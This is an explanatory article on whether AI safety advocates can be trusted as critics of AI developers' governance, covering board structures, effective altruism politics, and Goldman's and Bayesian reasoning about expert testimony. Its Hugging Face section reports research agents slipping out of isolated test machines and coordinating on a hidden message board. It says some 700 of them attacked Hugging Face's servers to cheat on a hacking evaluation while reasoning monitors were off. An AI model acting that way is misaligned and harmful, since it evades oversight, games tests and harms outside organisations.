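# Whether AI safety advocates can be trusted as critics of how AI developers govern themselves

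## Who criticises AI developers' governance, and who distrusts the critics

AI safety advocates are people and groups who publicly campaign for stronger protection against severe harm from artificial intelligence, and many of them spend much of their time criticising how AI companies govern themselves. In September 2026, whether to believe them became a national political issue in the United States. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the whole industry. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, his claims prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company heads to call for slower development. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism,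 not effective altruism", a swipe at a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much AI safety work. The following week, Curi and Caputo (2026) described in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* a memo then circulating in the White House, in which a political adviser to Trump wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Apart from Trump's denial, the dispute was mostly about the connections and motives of the people giving the warnings, rather than whether any particular warning was accurate.

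### What a developer governs for itself

The developers of the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others) themselves make most decisions about those models' safety. A developer's own governance consists of the boards, written policies and internal checks it uses to make these decisions, as distinct from the law.

An AI developer has a board at the top, and sometimes a second body that oversees the board. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement the company announced on 28 October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board oversees safety practice in both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured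 two terms. The company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, and the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

That is a strong check on paper, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the time of the change, only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. The foundation also owned 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI promised a second foundation-only director within a year, but ten months later it had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. The campaign also reports evidence in OpenAI's favour. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had held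 up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders still do not know when the committee did this, or why.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members who have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing portion of its directors. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

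The safety framework sits below the board. It is a published policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began to publish these frameworks in September 2023, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies commonly promise to stop deploying a model if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards against it are ready. METR (2025) also points out that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so a critic who calls a framework too weak has no agreed standard to judge it by.

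OpenAI has two of these documents. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, commits the company to stop further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain fields. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version because it omits that commitment and provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one provides for work with third parties on testing. A breach of the newer document can bring penalties under SB 53, a California law on AI safety. If that reading is right, critics mostly have to trust OpenAI to keep its stricter promises.

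Governance also includes daily decisions about how to test a model inside the company, when to release it and when to stop. As OpenAI's model Astra approached the critical level in hacking ability in August 2026, the company paused some training and testing, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The Preparedness Framework listed no safeguards for models at that level because OpenAI had planned to write the list before any model got there, and the company ended up choosing safeguards as it went.

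### The Hugging Face incident

The case that both sides now cite most often began in OpenAI's internal testing. In May and June 2026 the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in isolated virtual computers, most of which were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal service for installing software on 12 May, and that one of them reached the internet through it on 26 May. An internal team noticed both things in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem were not made aware of their significance. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation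 and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the improvised message board, and resumed its tests; by 8 July the agents had a new board. The evaluation, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks searched for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one of them shared login credentials it had found on the open internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the next days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took internal credentials and some private data. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an outside investigation at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. Hugging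 Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed its own part in it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The cheating was pointless. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

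OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them, and Not For Private Gain called the attack foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI and its critics agree on most of the facts but dispute how far a lack of knowledge explains the failure. OpenAI stresses that people in one part of the company did not know what others had seen. The advice of 27 June is harder to explain that way, since the responders had already tied the activity to the evaluation and let it run. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its automated monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also got into other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's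 case arguably the most serious.

### The critics

Critics vary greatly in how much they can see. Employees see the most, including unreleased models, training runs and internal alarms. After the breach became public, one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which no outsider could have known. Some employees object inside the company, while others leave and speak in public, as Coxon did. Before him, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI leads to human extinction. These critics' demands range from better internal procedures to a halt to the whole AI race.

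Watchdog nonprofits work almost entirely from the public record, comparing policies, court testimony and leaks with what a company does. Encode campaigns for AI legislation, and The Midas Project tracks whether AI companies keep their published promises. These groups mostly ask for disclosure and enforcement. Not For Private Gain, for instance, wants OpenAI to say what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, because the committee can approve or block only those. The public record leaves gaps, and Not For Private Gain concedes that it does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes before the July attack.

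Informed commentators also criticise developers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin went through the leaked text of a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. As he describes it, the bill would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and any order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, so he comes from the movement and is attacking the developer with the closest ties to it.

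Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models or examine a developer's safety practices, but they see only what the developer lets them see. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face incident. That is far more access than a watchdog gets but far less than an employee has. METR's request, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, is modest. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

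Academics can study released models and published policies, and some can also draw on earlier experience in industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work at Google and whose deep learning research helped launch modern AI, warns that AI systems could surpass human intelligence and act on their own. Other scholars reject that view and treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology.

Protest groups have no special access and ask for the most. Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. One of the movement's demands was that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else does too. PauseAI also wants a pause. Its reputation suffered in April, when police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly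 posted 34 messages on the group's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation.

Rival companies also criticise how AI developers govern themselves. They understand the technology and can often guess what a competitor is doing, but they gain when that competitor loses customers or trust. Musk sued OpenAI while running his own AI developer. In September 2026 he, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development, whereas protesters have called for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than the four executives, demanding an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in every domain) and a treaty with China.

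Even committed safety advocates disagree about the goal. The Center for AI Safety's November 2026 newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their models or to ensure that the most responsible developers stay ahead. Someone who holds the second view has reasons to want a particular developer to succeed.

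### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where their donations and work will help others most. The idea goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if we would ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we should also give up comforts to save strangers far away. An explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the organised movement to GiveWell, which began rating charities by results in 2007, and to Giving What We Can, whose founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, asked people in 2009 to donate at least a tenth of their income. GiveWell says that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives. Singer cites these figures in defence of the movement in *La guerra equivocada de Trump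 contra el altruismo eficaz*.

Effective altruists came to AI through their interest in catastrophes. Some adopted longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a top moral priority, and saw AI that escapes human control as one of the larger threats. The rationalists, a neighbouring online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had worried about this since the 2000s. Funding followed, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The movement has closer personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor now in prison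 for fraud, was an early investor. Dario and Daniela Amodei both say they are not effective altruists.

EA and AI safety are not the same thing, although Transformer's writer finds them very hard to separate in the public mind. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement has for many years given much more money to global health than to AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, adds that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Reporters also sort people differently. Texas Public Radio lists Yudkowsky among well-known effective altruists, while AFP puts him in a neighbouring community. Anyone who wants to discount a critic for belonging to EA first has to show that the critic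 belongs, and the movement has no formal boundary to check against.

### Those who distrust the critics

The most enthusiastic opponents are accelerationists, who hold that AI should advance as fast as possible with few restrictions. They overlap with a group of investors and executives that Texas Public Radio calls the tech right, which emphasises American dominance over China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that fears of human extinction were overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, who is still influential there, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations that push for regulation. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism. Several of these people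 have a financial stake in the outcome. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. It has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million.

Officials in the Trump administration repeat much of this and add a complaint about loyalty. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military, and one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets these attacks as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The movement's membership makes it an easy target. In a 2024 survey of members, 70% leaned left, 75% were white,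 and the average age was 32. Trump's supporters are split, though. His former strategist Steve Bannon appeared with Sanders in September 2026 to call for government oversight of AI companies.

Developers have their own reasons to question their critics' motives, and in 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to ask some critics about their funding. Trump's allies treat Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as the face of AI "doomerism", while safety advocates such as Wiblin accuse the company of trying to weaken the law.

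Distrust also comes from people who want more regulation. Researchers of AI's present harms, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a critical research paper, study biased algorithms, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of them argue that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from these harms and the companies responsible for them. Greenwood (2026) makes a similar complaint through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, describing a country that ignores its aviation engineers and instead pays new graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire targets who gets funding and attention, and would still have some force if the long-term risk were real. Some insiders partly agree. When a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about their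 community's mistakes, one of the most common answers was that it was too insular.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned as chief executive within days.
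- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers.
- 2025: OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofits that had criticised it, Encode and The Midas Project among them.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 26 August 2026: OpenAI published its technical report on the incident, and the outside investigators published theirs.
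- September 2026: Coxon resigned, the heads of leading developers called for slower development, and the Trump administration turned on effective altruism.
- November 2026: Supporters of AI regulation did well in the US midterm elections, although the Center for AI Safety thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results.

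## What it takes to trust a critic

A critic of an AI developer may offer a report of fact (the company did X), an assessment (X was inadequate, or broke a promise) or a prescription (development should slow down). A critic can be right about what a company did and wrong about what should happen next, and some of these claims require much less trust to accept than others. Even so, it is easy to accept or reject them all together, depending on what one thinks of the critic.

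### One complaint, taken apart

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) contains or leads to all of them. About 60 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies signed it, and the group's British branch published it on 29 August 2025. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Google and fifteen other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

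The facts are mostly dates, and nobody has to trust PauseAI to believe them. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, it published a short "model card" with a brief section on safety tests 22 days later, and a 17-page document with details of specific tests on 28 April. Google itself had described the report as "forthcoming" on 2 April, as Fortune (2025) reported a week later. The letter slightly exaggerates the delay by putting the model card "a month" after the release. The timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, gives the correct date of 16 April.

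Outsiders could not tell whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had examined Gemini before its release, and Google did not answer journalists who asked in April. The most damaging detail came from Google rather than its critics, when the company told TIME in August that the institute had received the model only after 25 March.

Whether Google broke its promises depends on how one reads them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Neither sets a deadline for publishing anything. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had already run safety tests and published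 no model card because the release was "experimental", although Google had just given the model to all its free users. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson maintained that the company was fulfilling its commitments.

PauseAI was fairly careful to claim only that Google had violated the "spirit" of commitment I, and it kept the charge of an explicit violation for commitment VIII. The second charge seems stronger, since Google had declined to explain the government's role even when reporters asked, but a defender could still point out that the commitment sets no deadline. Anyone who accepts PauseAI's verdict without reading the commitments is trusting its interpretation of them.

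They are also trusting its sense of proportion. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for its model Grok 4, and OpenAI had taken the same 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. That is a sensible reason for a British group, but someone who read only the letter could conclude that Google was unusually bad.

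The letter's proposals are modest: define deployment as public access, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Miller went further and called for "real regulation". PauseAI's French counterpart, Pause IA, wants companies to stop training the most advanced models until the conditions for real control exist (ChannelNews, *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7*, 2026). Google's late paperwork is only a small part of the case for such a pause. Accepting that case also requires views on how dangerous the models are, whether a pause would hold, what other countries would do in the meantime, and how much of AI's benefit is worth giving up for safety. The last is partly a question of values, on which no critic has special authority.

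### Goldman's question

A company and its critic may disagree about something a reader cannot settle alone, such as whether a safety test was good enough. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. He looked for similar checks on experts and suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments they exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, their interests and biases, and their track records.

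Experts' arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because much of what an expert says is "esoteric", in Goldman's term, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. But the novice can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, in which case the first probably knows more. Goldman distinguished this from debating skill, and he warned that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are. In the Gemini dispute, PauseAI answered the "experimental" defence by pointing out that anyone on the internet could use the model, while Google mostly repeated in its August statement that it was keeping its word. PauseAI did better by this test, though there was little debate to judge, since Google's press office gave only a short statement.

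When other experts agree with one side, it matters how they reached their view. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it again from a thousand followers, even if the guru is usually right. Rumours are similar, because the fourth person to repeat a story has often just heard it from the third. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert might have noticed a mistake, either by examining the facts independently or by testing the first expert's reasons. For the same reason, Goldman did not think creationists would become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

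AI safety advocates read one another's work and often have the same funders, so a hundred signatures on an open letter may represent far fewer than a hundred separate judgements. PauseAI acknowledges that its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask them to sign the Gemini letter. The politicians' signatures are good evidence of political support, but they are little evidence that Google broke commitment VIII unless the politicians had looked into it themselves. PauseAI's timeline cites Fortune for Google's silence in April, so it doesn't independently confirm Fortune's report. Company employees who repeat an official line add just as little evidence for it.

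Third parties can also appraise the experts themselves, for instance through degrees, professional accreditation or ratings. Goldman counted this as another form of agreement, because the people who award credentials usually check that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Credentials also have to fit the question. Geoffrey Hinton's reputation in deep learning is a much stronger reason to listen to him about what neural networks can do than about whether a company's board is independent enough.

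Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman thought it reasonable for a novice with nothing else to go on to trust an expert who has no reason to slant the truth over one who clearly does. Interests can distort sincere opinions as well as motivate lies. He cited a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap does not show that any particular company-sponsored report was wrong, and companies may have paid for studies of drugs they already expected to do well.

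Often both experts have something at stake, and then only a difference in their stakes helps an outsider choose between them. A developer nearly always has a stake in disputes about its own governance, so a critic's conflict of interest is not by itself a reason to believe the developer. Goldman worried more about biases shared by a whole research community, because the colleagues who might confirm an expert's claim have them too. One of his examples is a field that habitually exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is a hostile version of that suspicion, which outsiders would struggle to confirm or refute by asking more people in the field.

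Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence of expertise. He argued that novices can check one, even though doing so seems to require an expert, because some questions become easy to answer with time. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right probably knows the subject, especially if there were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely. That person can then vouch for others.

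Some claims that critics make about AI developers can be checked. OpenAI's promise of a second foundation-only director came with a one-year deadline, after which anyone can see whether a critic who doubted it was right. The claim that advanced AI may cause human extinction can't be confirmed until it is too late for the result to be useful. Advocates can therefore build a track record on what companies do, but a good record there is only indirect evidence that they are right about the largest risks.

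Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", since novices often cannot find out what they need to know. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, is more pessimistic about whether lay people can reliably solve the problem. That pessimism seems most justified for broad assessments and prescriptions. Readers can avoid the problem for many claims about what a company did by looking at the evidence directly.

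### When a motive matters

Logic textbooks name two mistakes people can make when they attack the source of a view, as Trump's allies did with safety advocates. The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The circumstantial ad hominem attributes an opponent's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* says textbooks typically dismiss this kind of reply as irrelevant, though, as its title shows, he disagrees with calling it a fallacy.

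Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who adopts a position on gun control because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong. Losing donations over it would not make it right either, although it might be evidence that she was sincere.

Klement's more useful point is that learning that a belief came from a bad source usually removes a reason to believe it without supplying a reason to think it false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is still right about half the time. A belief's source shows that it is probably false only if that source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. So the fact that effective altruists paid for a report may be a good reason not to accept its claims on trust, but it is a bad reason to conclude that the report is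 wrong. A reader who discounts the report for this reason has as much reason to believe or doubt its claims as before it came out.

The origin of a belief is clearly relevant when the belief itself is used as evidence. In their letter to Hassabis, the signatories mentioned that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10% or more. The implied argument is that people like that would not believe this without good reason. Klement showed that it is fair to answer such an argument with another explanation of the belief, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. If that explanation is convincing, the appeal to Hinton and Bengio loses its force, but any technical argument they have given still needs a separate answer.

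Motives matter most for testimony that nobody can check. When an OpenAI employee said there had been related incidents before the Hugging Face attack, outsiders had little to judge the claim by except the employee's position, honesty and possible reasons for exaggerating. The same applies to testimony in a company's favour. Outsiders cannot check the details of Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays, so it matters that he chairs the committee. Witnesses also need access to the facts. Goldman described a man who calls out the make and colour of passing cars but turns out to be blindfolded, so he cannot know what he is reporting even if he is sincere.

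Motives also affect what a critic leaves out. A campaigner can mislead without saying anything false, by quoting only the worst line of a long report or by not mentioning that competitors did the same thing. Readers can usually catch this by reading the rest of the report and looking up what competitors did.

A critic's motive hardly matters when the evidence is an authenticated document. Not For Private Gain has a strong motive to look for embarrassing material about OpenAI, and it quotes the company's responders as advising that stopping the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack "was not required". The campaign's hostility is a reason to check the quotation and read what surrounds it, but not to discount it if it is genuine.

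### How much an objection should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, makes some of this more precise. It is used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's initial level of belief. The example below uses invented figures to show how the reasoning works and does not rate any real critic.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company broke its own safety policy, and then a critic objects. This critic objects in 90% of cases where a company has broken its policy, but also in 45% of cases where it has not. In 200 similar cases, there would be 60 breaches, and the critic would object to 54 of them. The critic would also object in 63 of the 140 cases without a breach. So 54 of the 117 objections would be correct, which raises the chance of a breach from 30% to about 46%.

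The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 90 ÷ 45, or 2. The table shows the same calculation for other evidence, starting from 30% each time.

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if there was a breach | Chance if there was none | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance of a breach |
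|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic objects | 90% | 45% | 2 | 46% |
| A critic who always objects does so again | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |
| An authenticated document indicates a breach | 80% | 2% | 40 | 94% |
| Two critics object, the second only repeating the first | 90% | 45% | 2 | 46% |
| Two equally reliable critics object independently | 81% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| The critic clears the company | 10% | 55% | 0.18 | 7% |

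A critic who always objects leaves the reader's estimate at 30%. This illustrates Klement's point that such an objection is worthless as evidence but does not make the company any more likely to be innocent. An opponent who shows that a critic is hopelessly biased therefore only returns the reader to the original estimate.

The document is so much stronger as evidence because it would rarely turn up if the company had kept to its policy. Most of that strength comes from the authentication. If the reader could not rule out a forgery or a misleading extract, and so thought such a document would appear in 20% of innocent cases instead of 2%, the result would be only about 63%.

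Goldman used the same rule to prove his point about agreement. To find the combined effect of two critics' objections, the reader multiplies the first critic's likelihood ratio by a second ratio. Given that the first critic has objected, this second ratio is the probability that the second critic also objects if there was a breach, divided by the probability that they do so if there was none. A blind follower repeats the first critic in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's objection adds no evidence. Goldman added that a less faithful follower can also add nothing. This is true of someone who repeats the first critic's objections only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether or not the objection is correct.

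Most real critics are somewhere between a follower and an independent witness. Suppose the second critic reads the first one's report, does some checking, and endorses it in 95% of cases where the company broke its policy and 80% of cases where it did not. The second number is then about 1.2 (95 divided by 80), and the chance of a breach rises from 46% to about 50%. The endorsement is some evidence of a breach, but much weaker evidence than a separate investigation that would raise the chance to 63%.

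People can also agree completely about a critic and still disagree about the company. A reader who began at 10% would be at about 18% after the first critic's objection, and one who began at 60% would be at 75%. Each might think the other was naive about the critic, when they had already disagreed about the company before the critic spoke.

The last row of the table shows that if the critic examines the case and clears the company, the chance of a breach falls from 30% to about 7%. That is much stronger evidence than the same critic's objection, because this critic misses only one real breach in ten and so would be unlikely to approve if the company had broken its policy. Approval from a hostile critic who raises many false alarms but seldom misses a real breach can therefore be valuable, provided that the critic examined the case and did not simply stay silent.

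## The charge that critics want to slow AI down

David Sacks, Shyam Sankar and several officials in the Trump administration have made versions of the same argument against safety advocates. Put into steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The people who criticise AI developers belong to a network, which opponents usually identify with effective altruism.
2. The network wants AI development to slow down.
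3. Its members criticise developers because they want that.
4. Other people should therefore discount the criticism.

The argument can hold even if the critics are sincere, which makes it a more serious objection than the insults that often come with it. Someone who believes that AI is moving too fast may see every accident at a developer as a reason to stop, much as a lifelong opponent of nuclear power may see every leak at a reactor.

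### How opponents make the case

Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" and suggests that these organisations sustain themselves by spreading fear. According to Scribner, Sacks complains that the regulation they want could make the United States less competitive.

Sankar makes a more developed argument. In a post on X that Yáñez-Richards quotes, he compared safety advocates to the revolutionary vanguard of Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that the vanguard claimed to know where history was inevitably going, that safety advocates claim to know humanity's odds, and that both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good. According to a summary in The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, his essay for the American publication The Free Press presented effective altruism as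 the ideology behind the AI safety movement and accused its adherents of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning, because Bankman-Fried had promised to spend his fortune protecting humanity but had stolen billions of dollars from customers.

Sankar has a point about authority. A fairly small group with unusual views about the future wants rules that would bind everyone, and people who don't share those views can reasonably expect a say. But that objection is to what advocates propose, and it has little to do with whether OpenAI's monitors were running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Bankman-Fried's fraud shows that talk of saving the world can hide self-interest, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

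The administration's own campaign began in mid-September 2026. Singer thinks Under Secretary Emil Michael was the first to suggest publicly, in a Fox News interview on 15 September, that effective altruism lay behind Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Michael called the ideology behind it "pretty dystopian". Besides its "Americanism" slogan, the Defense Department posted that the new frontier of AI belonged to "us" and not to the doomers. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, also describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. Singer suspects the campaign stems from a quarrel in February, when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human involvement.

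Officials also have policy reasons for opposing a slowdown. Forlini reports that the administration fears losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. Those reasons would apply even if every critic were impartial, so they don't show whether a critic is credible.

Press accounts differ about the memo that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it and reported on it on 24 September, attribute it to "a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House". Singer mentions the adviser but not that the person works outside the White House, and Yáñez-Richards names no author. Yáñez-Richards also attributes the word "globalist" to the memo, whereas Curi and Caputo quote it from an unnamed source close to the administration. The memo was therefore not a statement of the White House's position, although people there were reading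 it.

Singer gives the memo's title as, roughly, "Effective Altruism: Opposition Research File". Opposition research is material a political campaign collects to damage an opponent, and the memo fits that description. Its author accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without tying any of these directly to Amodei. The author also counts Amodei among the people who built the movement, and calls his and his sister's connections to it "The Anthropic knot". The connections are real. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Amodei's sister, was once Amodei's roommate, as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts. But Amodei founded neither of the organisations the movement grew from.

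Some of the hostility comes from outside Trump's circle. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and their statements about AI safety were "bullshit".

### What critics want

Critics disagree a good deal about how fast AI should be developed, and some have asked for nothing that would affect the pace. A company could meet METR's request for incident logs and independent investigations, for example, without slowing down. METR's staff may still have private views about speed. The Free Press Journal reports that Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026, saw a serious risk that current systems' behaviour did not match human intentions reliably enough for them to improve themselves safely.

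The letter that opponents cite most, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Within a day, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. They wrote that developers might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

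The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that they helped organise it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

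In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the letter and stressed that it was a request to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace now. He complained that many opponents ignored this distinction. He also admired the drafters' wording. They wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown, and they did not spell out the full danger as he sees it, so people with milder views could sign. An opponent could fairly reply that the letter is therefore a first step towards a slowdown, since nobody needs tools for pacing AI unless they might use them. But it's wrong to say that everyone who signed had asked for AI to slow down.

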